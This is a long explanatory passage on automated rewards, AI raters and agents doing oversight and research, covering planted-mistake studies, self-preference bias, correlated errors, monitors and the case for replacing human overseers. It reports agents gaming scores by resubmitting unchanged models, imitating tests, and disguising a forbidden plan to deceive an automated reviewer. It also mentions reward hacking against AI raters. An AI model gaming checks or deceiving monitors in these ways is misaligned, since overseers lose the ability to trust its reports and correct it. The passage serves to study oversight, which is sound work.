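One mistake involved rounding in Python. When a number is exactly halfway between two whole numbers, Python rounds it to the even one, so 54.5 becomes 54. The model rounded up to 55 instead, as many schools teach, and made this mistake in 61% of its answers to such questions. After three training rounds in which the correct answers came from running the code, the share fell to 4%. In comparison runs that never trained on such cases, it ended at 37% and 56%.

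The researchers then introduced a different mistake by fine-tuning the model to read "at most *n*" as "less than *n*". Suppose an exercise asks how many of the prices 4, 7, 9, 9 and 12 are at most 9. The right answer is 4, but the model writes a program that counts prices below 9. The computer runs this program correctly and returns 2, which becomes the answer key.

Chauhan and colleagues found the misreading in the answer keys for all 1,302 exercises they could check. Training on these keys never raised the share of correct answers above 3%. They acknowledge that this failure is almost guaranteed once the misreading is in the program. Its practical importance depends on how often a model's real misunderstandings affect both its exercises and its reference solutions, which an experiment with a planted mistake can't show.

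A version of the model without the planted mistake could write better answer keys. With these keys, right answers rose to between 23% and 58% after three rounds, and one run reached 88% after six. The check therefore had to come from something that didn't share the mistake, but it didn't have to be human. Chauhan and colleagues knew which model to use because they had planted the mistake. A developer who doesn't know the mistakes can't choose a second model this way. Even the version without the planted mistake shared another mistake with the trained model on 5% to 34% of the relevant exercises.

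### When a correct key is not enough

The second planted mistake was to count positions from zero, so the model almost always took "the third smallest" number to be the fourth. Most of the answer keys were now correct, but the model's answers hardly ever matched them, so it had almost no correct solutions to train on. After six rounds in one run, the share of answers with the mistake had fallen only from 100% to 96%. A checker can reward only what the model already does occasionally, and Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the model may need a hint or a demonstration to start correcting the mistake.

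Correcting a mistake sometimes created a new one. After the model had learned to include prices equal to the limit, it began to include prices above the limit when no price equaled it, such as counting an item priced at 17 when the limit was 16. By the third round, it overcounted in 18% to 38% of answers to such questions.

The limit was missing from the list of prices in only 4 of its 10,924 exercises on this topic, so the training data fitted both the correct rule and a rule that counts the nearest price at or above the limit. A developer who tested only the original mistake would have seen steady improvement.

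The researchers tried to fill the gap by asking the model for exercises in which no price equals the limit. None of the 2,061 exercises they could check met this condition. The model often kept a matching price in the list and changed the question instead, for example by adding that "the cap value itself does not count". The misreading then gives the right answer, so even a perfect answer key can't correct it. The version without the planted mistake produced the requested kind of exercise 27% of the time, but it also sometimes rewrote the question. A loop that writes its own exercises can therefore stray from the intended task even when every answer is correct for the question as written.

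### What people still supply

Automatic checkers remove the need for a person to judge each answer, but they test only some of the qualities that make an answer useful.

| Source of reward | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Running a program | The output, and whether it matches the tests | Whether the tests cover what users need |
| A proof checker | Whether the proof is valid | Whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, and whether it is worth proving |
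| The rules of a game | Who won | Whether winning this game is a useful goal |
| Existing text | Whether the prediction matches the text | Whether the text is true or worth imitating |

People usually supply what automatic rewards lack by writing the rules and the specification and choosing the tasks. This takes more work in programming than in games because each new project needs its own tests, and the SWE-bench audits found that such tests are often wrong.

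*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes five levels of decreasing human involvement in training. At L0, people provide an answer or judgement for every example. L1 reuses human standards through reward models, AI judges and written criteria. At L2, rewards come from the model's own confidence, existing references or events in an environment. L3 adds tasks and environments that the system generates or finds for itself. At L4, which the paper presents as an ideal, tasks, rewards and models develop together while people concentrate on intent, safety limits and independent oversight.

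The ladder measures how much continuing work people do, not how reliable the training is. Majority voting and running code both belong to L2, although voting repeats the model's errors and running code can correct some of them. A developer can move up a level by replacing human labels with either votes or a proof checker. Both save the same amount of labour, but with voting the developer loses the independent check.

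The experiments with planted mistakes suggest that a model could take over some of the specification work, as long as it doesn't share the trained model's misunderstandings. Human authors can misread a request too. A person who wants the software can add information about its purpose that the code and a second model may lack.

### Work without an automatic checker

For many valuable tasks, no program can decide whether the result is good. Yang and colleagues name creative writing, open-ended questions and complicated tasks for AI agents, where several results may be acceptable and their quality depends on context, people's preferences or consequences that appear much later. A business plan may take years to succeed or fail, which makes the outcome of little use for training.

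Majority voting works for maths because a computer can tell when two solutions end in the same number. It is harder to apply to essays, because two good essays on the same subject may have hardly a sentence in common, so there is nothing obvious to count. Researchers have tried grouping answers by meaning, but agreement then depends on how the software groups them, and a common opinion can still be wrong.

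Programs can check some tasks only in part. A program can confirm that a report has fewer than 500 words and includes the required headings, or that a travel booking appears in the airline's system, but it can't determine whether the report is persuasive or whether the traveller would have preferred a later flight. For those judgements, developers use reward models or have another AI model apply written criteria. In both cases, the standards come from people.

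## AI raters in place of human raters

An AI rater is a model that makes judgements human raters would otherwise make. It may pick the better of two answers, score one answer against a rubric, or look for faults in a long transcript, as the outside model in CARE does. Training then uses its judgements as if they were human labels. People no longer judge each answer, but they still have to specify what the rater should look for and check whether it does so correctly.

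### From written principles to labels

The best-known early version is Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, in which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They began with a model trained only to be helpful, so it also helped with harmful requests. When a user wanted to break into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers then prompted the model first to criticise its own reply and then to rewrite it. In the rewrite, the model called the idea an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The model revised each reply four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and the researchers fine-tuned a new model on the revisions.

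The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised replies were generally less harmful. For the largest models, asking directly for a revision without a criticism worked almost as well.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each harmful request, and a separate model compared them using a principle for choosing the less harmful one. Bai and colleagues used the probabilities it gave to the two replies as the label, such as 70% for the first and 30% for the second. These labels worked much better than labels that only named the preferred reply, probably because they preserved the rater's uncertainty. The team then trained a reward model on them and ran reinforcement learning as usual.

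Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human harm labels, but the comparison was not quite even. The workers who provided those labels had rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the final test, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer replies that explained the assistant's objection. Some of the AI raters' advantage may therefore come from better instructions, which human raters could also have followed.

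Too much training on the AI labels made the assistant preachy. It scolded users and added stock reassurances, such as telling them they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers noticed this by reading its replies; the AI rater's labels had not revealed the problem. Rewriting the principles to discourage such reactions seemed to help. This meant editing only a few sentences, whereas the same change of standard with human raters would have required a new round of labelling.

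### A model that rates its own answers

In Constitutional AI, the model that compared replies stayed fixed. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the same model to write answers and to rate them, so the rater changed with training. Their version of Llama 2, with 70 billion weights, wrote four answers to each request and scored each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The rubric gave one point each for qualities such as relevance, completeness and clarity. Direct preference optimization then trained the model to prefer the answer with the highest average score to the one with the lowest, and the improved model rated the answers in the next round.

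After two such rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo had risen from 9.9% to 20.4%, as judged by GPT-4. The researchers also compared answers to 50 requests themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and likewise preferred the later versions. But the average length of an answer had grown from 1,092 to 2,552, which may have helped the model win. The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that it had mainly learned to make better use of what it already knew.

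The model also became a slightly better rater over the two self-rewarding rounds. Before learning to judge, it ordered pairs of answers as people had in 65.1% of cases. Training on 1,630 examples of judging raised this to 78.7%, and the self-rewarding rounds raised it to 81.7%. Most of the improvement came from the examples, which the researchers had kept only if their scores matched human rankings. The wording of the rubric mattered even more, since with a different five-point scale the untrained model agreed with people in only 26.6% of cases, compared with 65.1%.

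This loop was not fully closed, because a separate model wrote the new requests and another company's model, Claude 2, judged validation answers to decide when to stop each round of training. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives a theory of a purer version in which "the training loop is entirely self-contained". That version uses one of the confidence rewards from the previous section and no rubric.

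### The work that people kept

Both systems removed a large amount of labelling, but people still supplied something at nearly every step.

| Work | Constitutional AI | Self-Rewarding Language Models |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | People wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 harmful requests | A fixed model wrote them, imitating human examples |
| Standard | Researchers wrote 16 principles | Researchers wrote the rubric |
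| Examples of judging | Researchers wrote a few | Human rankings filtered 1,630 |
| Comparisons | AI made 182,831 for harm; people made 135,296 for helpfulness | The model made all of them after the first stage |
| Final test | Crowdworkers made over 18,000 comparisons | GPT-4, with a small human check |

The principles in Constitutional AI contain very little text. Bai and colleagues say they chose them in an ad hoc way, and recommend that a wider group of people revise them for real use. A poor principle, like a mistake in a grader, can affect thousands of judgements, so writing the principles deserves more care per sentence than the human rating it replaces.

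Yang and colleagues point out that open-ended work becomes harder for people to evaluate as reasoning traces grow longer, and that even experts may need a model's help to find errors in the hardest tasks.

### Cost and agreement with people

AI raters can cost far less than human raters. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, paid $77.81 for two commercial models to score 2,000 answers on five qualities. They estimate that having three people score each answer, at $25 an hour, would have cost between $5,000 and $7,500. An AI rater can also rescore an entire dataset whenever the rubric changes, which few developers could afford to pay people to do.

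On ordinary conversations, AI raters agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. Yang, Hu and colleagues cite figures from MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, in which human raters agreed with each other in 81% to 82% of comparisons and GPT-4 agreed with human raters in 80% to 85%. This is a strong argument for using a model for such work if a developer would otherwise hire ordinary raters.

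But agreement rates don't show whether the disagreements follow a pattern. A single AI rater that overrates long answers will do so throughout, and the model in training can learn to exploit this error.

### Favouring its own answers

A rater that prefers its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. To separate the two, Yang, Hu and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers from 20 other models, then looked only at pairs whose scores were within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models judged such pairs twice, with the answers in opposite orders. The bias measure is

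β = ρ − ρ₀,

where ρ is how often the model picked its own answer in both orders, and ρ₀ is how often it picked a designated answer in both orders when neither answer was its own.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from Meituan, had a ρ of 0.741 and a ρ₀ of 0.434, which gives a bias of +0.307. At the other end, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.229, so it tended to favour other models' answers. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, and nine significantly favoured those of other models. A developer therefore can't assume that every rater favours its own answers, or apply one correction to all of them.

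These numbers depend on two other AI raters, GPT-5 and Gemini, to determine which answers are equally good. If LongCat-Flash-Chat favored an answer for a good reason that neither of their ratings reflected, that preference would look like bias. Three human experts checked the method on deliberately difficult cases, and their groupings matched the method's for 79.8% of pairs.

The value of ρ₀ also shows how much the order of the answers matters. A rater that ignored order would pick the same answer both times, and this would be the designated answer in about half of the pairs, so ρ₀ would be about 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came fairly close, at 0.422. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored only 0.105, which suggests that order determined about four-fifths of its verdicts. This does less damage than it might seem, because the answers were nearly equal in quality. Asking twice with the order swapped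 and counting a reversed verdict as a tie removes much of the problem, but doubles the number of queries.

Yang, Hu and colleagues also asked the more biased raters to choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer chosen on most of these criteria won. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average, so most of the bias remained. The method probably helps because a single familiar feature of style is less likely to determine the whole verdict.

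### Problems the rater cannot solve

Tasks with known answers allow a cleaner test. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues had 11 models answer mathematics, general knowledge and programming questions, then compare their answers with those of seven other models. Models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. On mathematics problems that only one of the two models had solved, the strongest models were usually right when they preferred their own answer (96.6% of the time for Qwen2.5-72B).

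When its own answer was wrong and the other was right, the same model still chose its own in 86% of cases in mathematics and 73% in general knowledge. The two results are compatible because such cases were rare. For example, suppose a model has the only right answer in 95 of 100 comparisons and always chooses it. If it wrongly prefers its own answer in four of the other five, 95 of its 99 votes for itself are still correct.

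High average accuracy can therefore hide a serious weakness in a self-rewarding loop. The model could learn to solve something new only from the five remaining comparisons, and it judges four of them wrongly. This may partly explain why Yuan's model did not improve at mathematics.

A rater was less likely to defend its own wrong answer when it wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and models trained for long reasoning did best. Before relying on a rater's verdicts, a developer can also test whether the rater can solve the kind of problem it will judge. This becomes harder when a model works on problems nobody has solved, because there are no answers to test against.

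AI raters can also fail without self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues mention an experiment in which a fake model that gave the same output to every request got top win rates from AI raters. Training against such a rater could lead to similar reward hacking.

### Faults that two raters both miss

The obvious remedy is a second rater. Suppose two raters each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, the second catches 90% of the faults the first missed, and only 1% get past both. If the second misses 60% of the faults the first missed, 6% get past both. The second rater misses 10% of all faults in either case, so testing each rater separately can't show the difference.

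A weaker checker can even be the better choice. If it misses 20% of all faults, independently of the first checker, only 2% would get past both. A person, a program or an unusual model might fill this role despite being less accurate than the second model. The advantage comes from making different mistakes, so people who share the models' blind spots would not provide it.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models share mistakes. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure has to subtract the agreement expected from their accuracy. For multiple-choice questions, it is

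κ = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ)/(1 − *c*ₑ),

where *c*ₒ is the observed agreement and *c*ₑ is the agreement expected from two independent models. If every question has *n* options and the models give the right option average probabilities of *a* and *b*, then

*c*ₑ = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)/(*n* − 1).

The second term accounts for independent models that happen to choose the same wrong option. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options. Independent models would agree on about 65% of the questions. If these two agree on 80%, κ is about 0.42, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure calculates *c*ₒ from the probabilities that the models give to every option, so two models that only slightly prefer different options still count as similar.

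The researchers then asked nine models to mark other models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and the average correlation between marks and similarity was 0.84. More accurate models also tend to be more similar to a good judge, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version, where the right answers were known, the small model had scored 41% and the larger one 51%.

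Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern with a simpler measure, how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It also finds that this rate is even higher when the models share a developer or base architecture.

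If the trend continues, AI raters will share more blind spots just as their remaining errors become harder for people to find. But Goel tested openly available models from early 2025 or before, so the results can't show whether the trend holds among today's strongest models. The results also come from multiple-choice tests, and they establish a correlation without showing that similarity causes the higher marks.

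Differences between models can help with training as well as judging. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had specialised in the task. The larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' 79.2%. They gained more on tasks where the larger and smaller models had made different mistakes. This is good evidence that a rater need not be better than the model it trains, though true labels would have raised the larger models' accuracy to 86.3%.

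### Raters from other families

Choosing a rater from another developer should remove direct self-preference and reduce the overlap in mistakes. It doesn't make the two models independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied a panel of ten AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that *n* correlated ones are worth is

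*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

where ρ is now the average correlation. With ten judges and a correlation of 0.21, this gives about 3.5, which matches their estimate. A hundred such judges would be worth only 4.6, and no number of them would be worth more than 4.8. In the earlier example, a correlation of 0.21 between the two checkers' misses would let 2.9% of faults pass both, nearly three times as many as with independent checkers.

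In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors. A pipeline that promotes whichever version wins a panel's vote could therefore replace a model without good evidence that the new version is better.

Using a different kind of rater may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with cheaper, faster specialised scoring models. The language models also made nearly all of one scoring model's confident errors, even when told not to read the rubric too literally. The paper suggests several possible causes, including shared training and unwritten conventions that human raters followed, but its data can't distinguish between them. If the unwritten conventions are responsible, a better rubric would help more than another rater.

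### Small sets of trusted labels

Hossain and colleagues propose measuring each judge on a small set of trusted examples, then using the same set to find shared mistakes and choose a way of combining votes. Suppose an AI rater accepts 80% of a model's answers. On 100 good and 100 bad answers labelled by experts, it accepts 95 of the good ones and 30 of the bad ones. If *q* is the true share of good answers, then

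0.95*q* + 0.30(1 − *q*) = 0.80,

so *q* is about 77%. With only 100 bad examples, the 30% figure could easily be off by nine percentage points, but that would still put *q* between about 73% and 80%. Two hundred expert labels can therefore correct an average based on a million AI verdicts, provided that the labelled answers resemble the ones the rater is judging.

The correction works for the average but doesn't identify which accepted answers are bad, so the bad ones remain in the training data unless something else catches them. A small calibration set is also unlikely to reveal rare faults. A fault that affects one answer in a thousand would probably not appear among 200 random examples, so the rater could miss it every time without affecting the calibration results.

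The trusted labels for mathematics and code can come from known answers or sound tests, as in the audit of a verifier, but labels for tone or helpfulness have to come from people.

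## Agents as reviewers and researchers

AI raters usually score one answer at a time. Developers also use agents, which are language models that run code and use other tools over many steps. These agents review software, monitor other agents and carry out experiments. A human overseer would otherwise do much of this work.

### Three parts of oversight

An overseer has to notice a possible fault, judge whether it is one, and have the authority to stop the work. Suppose an agent notices that a training program discards every conversation longer than 20,000 words. This may be a sensible way to save resources if the model is a chatbot that answers short questions, but it is a serious mistake if the model is an assistant that works through legal files. Someone who knows the model's purpose has to decide which it is, and someone has to be able to halt a training run that may already have cost a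 lot of money.

Different people or programs can do each part. In CARE, an outside model found the failures, the business owners' written procedures largely determined what counted as a failure, and a person approved each release.

The three parts also need different tests. Researchers can measure fault-finding by counting how many known faults an agent catches. They can test its decisions only by comparing them with some standard. Authority is something a person or organisation grants, not an ability, so a test can only show how well an agent would use it.

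### Finding faults

An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they take effect. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site.

Engineers had already missed all of those bugs, so the figure shows what the agent could add to their work, but not how well it would do without them. Suppose engineers catch 90 of 100 serious bugs and the other 10 cause incidents. An agent that catches three of those 10 is useful, but nobody has tested it on the other 90. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless changes the agent would have flagged, which matters because a reviewer that objected to every change would catch every bug.

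Anthropic also uses automated monitors to watch its agents. In August 2026, about 30,000 of these agents were doing research and engineering at any one time. One monitor checks each action before the agent takes it. The journalist Anjaly Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that it blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A second system examines the agents' work afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person.

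These numbers measure how much checking takes place, not how accurate it is. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses most misbehavior. The software also selects the 50 transcripts, so people may not see the kinds of faults it fails to detect.

### Research with a fixed target

Agents have done best at research when people had already defined success as a score. In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that they recovered,

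(*a* − *f*)/(*c* − *f*),

where *f* is the weak supervisor's own performance, *c* is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers, and *a* is its performance under weak supervision. If *f* is 60% and *c* is 80%, recovering 23% of the gap gives 64.6%, while recovering 97% gives 79.4%.

Two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week, and the agents recovered 97%. The agents used about $18,000 of computing and worked for 800 hours in total, whereas two people working an ordinary week would have spent about 80. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. An agent that sees its score after each attempt may find methods that work only in the test setting.

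In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested more thoroughly whether agents' methods would transfer. They chose ten faults in language models, including deception, made-up claims and agreement with a user's mistaken beliefs. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours devising ways to train it out of a small open model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and a separate program then scored the model on three to five public tests.

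The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the improvements on these tests, each expressed as a share of the greatest possible improvement, so they couldn't make up for failing one test by doing very well on the others. A method that achieved 80% on two tests and nothing on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%. The program also disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

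For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved results on a test they had never seen. The methods selected for further study still helped with models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced the unwanted behaviour in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke it.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the faults. The best agent method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. However, the agents had about 150 scored attempts per fault, while the researchers had about four. Random noise alone would make the best of 150 equally good methods score about 2.6 standard errors above its true performance, compared with about one standard error for the best of four.

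The researchers also couldn't see their scores and try again. For three faults, no human proposal both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. A researcher who had known this could have weakened the training and resubmitted. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They see it as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

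Chen, Wen and Kirchner also started 30 runs from a human proposal. The agents did no better than in 30 runs where they chose their own direction, so experienced researchers added little on these problems by suggesting a method. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's own choice of tests, made before the agents started, seems to have mattered more, because methods that agents developed against a single test did not generalise.

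A monitor and a second review, which used the same Claude model as the agents, identified cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In other attempts, agents imitated the tests in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to deceive the automated reviewer. The true rate could be higher, particularly if the monitor and the agents share blind spots. None of the methods selected for further study came from an attempt flagged for cheating.

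In the final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result was 65% on a simulated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This suggests a weaker model can do useful work on a stronger successor. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the score on the same audit, so 65% may be too favourable, and the audit covered only the ten faults people had selected.

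### Research without a fixed target

Most research questions have no built-in score for judging an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents on two such questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took the questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent, again based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agents' work as if they were reviewing it for the conference.

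The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering. They had also searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and run hundreds of experiments and checks. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents' first ideas also resembled the human authors' ideas, but the agents tested them badly. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other tried a few ways to use a model's internal workings to detect unfamiliar data. When these failed, it concluded that no such method would work, which one grader called "a huge leap".

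The agents could ask AI reviewers for comments, and the reviewers found many of the same weaknesses as the human experts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. But it listed fatal problems alongside minor ones, and the agents failed to judge which mattered most, so they added caveats instead of rethinking the research. A more lenient outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports.

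Kirgis and colleagues can't say whether the AI reviewers recognise good research. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have produced the same results. The human graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a small sample, although repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. Newer models may do better, and the researchers plan to test some.

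Claude Opus 4.8 did well in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study and badly in the one by Kirgis and colleagues, most likely because the first group had turned its goals into tests before the agents started. In the second study, the agents had to decide for themselves what counted as a good answer, and they accepted weak evidence.

### Choosing the next step

Research also involves many smaller decisions about what to try next. Anthropic tested how well models make these decisions, using records of its researchers' sessions with Claude. It selected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour, showed several models only the work up to that point, and asked each for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It judged Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better in 51% of cases, and that of Claude Mythos Preview,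 the best model tested, in 64%.

When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had made a good choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

Neither percentage applies to research as a whole. If a researcher takes a detour at a share *w* of decisions and chooses well at all the others, the model's overall success rate is roughly

0.64*w* + 0.20(1 − *w*).

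If the researcher goes wrong at 10% of decisions, the model does better in about 24% of cases. That share reaches 50% only if the researcher goes wrong at about two-thirds of decisions. To follow the model's advice only when it was better, a researcher would have to know in advance which decisions were about to go wrong.

Hindsight may also have made the two percentages more extreme, because the judge had information about where the researcher's choice had led, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion. This favours the model in the first set, where the researcher's choice was a known detour, and the researcher in the second, where it was a known success. A general preference for Claude would have raised both percentages, so the low second one is some evidence against a strong bias of that kind.

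The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number alone, because both come from the same moments, judged the same way. But with only 129 cases, each figure could be off by eight or nine percentage points.

### How much of the work agents do

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses a scale from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where no human takes part. "Leads" refers to AL4, where Claude completes most of a task from a short instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction, and more than 90% of the work was at this level or above. None of the work had reached AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at that level would identify a problem, decide what to do, and build,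 test and deploy a solution.

Anthropic based the estimate on internal documents, including Slack messages. These can show who did the work but may reveal much less about how carefully anyone checked it, so a supervisor who reads every result and one who approves everything unread might both appear as AL4.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Someone had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

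The intervention figure comes from an AI classifier and leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The excluded tasks probably include many of the hardest to check, so the figure may not apply to such tasks. Anthropic's figures are difficult to compare with OpenAI's because Anthropic counted a session as successful only if nobody had to correct the agent. By that measure, it reported a 76% success rate for Claude on its most open-ended coding tasks in May.

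OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. It also found that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text its agents produce. That share alone doesn't show that people do most of the planning, because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence while carrying out a project takes thousands of lines of code. OpenAI's target for March 2028 is an automated researcher that, according to Fortune (2026), could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

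Human attention already limits how fast agents can work. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, Anthropic's agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

The most recent outside estimate comes from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, but considered that share very uncertain. It also warned that the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate real progress. Anthropic's researchers were still using the models mainly as assistants. If the estimate is right, AI can greatly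 speed up development while people continue to direct the work.

### Authority to stop

Agents already hold some power to stop other agents. Anthropic's monitor can block an action, and in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's experiment, an automated reviewer had to approve each method's code before training. In both cases, people decided how much power to give the agent.

Kirgis and colleagues' study also shows how well agents decide when to stop their own work. Both agents could abandon an approach at any time. They dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours, then kept working on weak ideas for most of the remaining time. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, even though their own reviewer still rejected the papers.

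At OpenAI, people decide whether to pause a training run, but stopping one project doesn't necessarily reduce the total amount of work. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted experiments on its Astra model because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved computing power to other models, offsetting about 85% of the fall. An overseer who wanted to slow research as a whole would have needed authority over those models too.

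### The replacement argument

The case for replacing human overseers with agents can seem simple:

1. Agents find more faults per hour than people do.
2. Oversight consists of finding faults.
3. Therefore, agents can replace human overseers.

The first premise is plausible for much routine work. Agents can read every change to a large codebase, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid about $4 an hour for an agent, compared with $150 for a human researcher. But faults per hour is a poor measure if the faults differ in importance. An agent that reports 30 small errors and misses the one that invalidates an experiment has a higher count than a person who reports only that one. A defender of the premise could weight faults by seriousness, but somebody would then have to decide how serious each one is.

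*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that both people and agents may miss some faults in research on making AI systems behave as intended. Some of this research involves vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that nobody notices, leaving developers confident in an unsafe model. According to the paper, this could happen even if no agent tried to sabotage the research. A high rate of finding bugs in code wouldn't rule it out, because researchers measure that rate using bugs that somebody has already found.

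The conclusion doesn't follow from the first premise even when the count is accurate. A less accurate checker is still useful if it makes different mistakes, so replacing people with agents would do little harm only if people rarely found anything the agents had missed.

The second premise leaves out deciding and stopping, but a defender could add that agents can do those too. Written standards already settle many cases, and agents can apply them. Anthropic suggests that research judgement may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire. The improvement from 51% to 64% gives this some support.

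The repaired argument still lacks an explanation of where the standards come from. In their survey of self-improving systems, Chen and colleagues separate the problem of verifying a result from the earlier problem of choosing what deserves evaluation. Better verifiers help with the first problem but don't solve the second. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents depended on other people's choices because they could work only on faults for which a test existed, and would have had no score to improve for a new kind of fault.

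Agents may become better at suggesting which faults to look for, but greater accuracy can't settle every decision. A new model might help most of its users while exposing a few people to serious harm, and two well-informed people could agree on all the likely consequences and still disagree about whether to release it. A developer could let an agent decide, but a human would still have chosen to give the agent that authority.

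Another objection is that an agent's reviews would also need checking. If a second agent checks them, somebody has to check the second agent, and so on. Those who favor replacing human overseers with agents can reply that human oversight has the same problem, since a manager who checks an engineer can also be wrong.

The fact that every agent needs a check does not by itself mean that the final check must be human, because no chain of reviewers, human or artificial, ends with one who never makes mistakes. The chain needs evidence its reviewers can't change, such as a failed experiment or a customer who never received a refund. That evidence can show that a reviewer was wrong, whether the reviewer is human or automated.

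A self-improving pipeline may train its next AI reviewer on data that the current one approved, so a mistake can pass from one reviewer to the next. Human reviewers come from outside the pipeline, so they can more easily have different blind spots. But if they work for the company that wants to release the model, they have a reason to overlook its faults. A human employee may therefore be less independent than an outside laboratory using automated tests.

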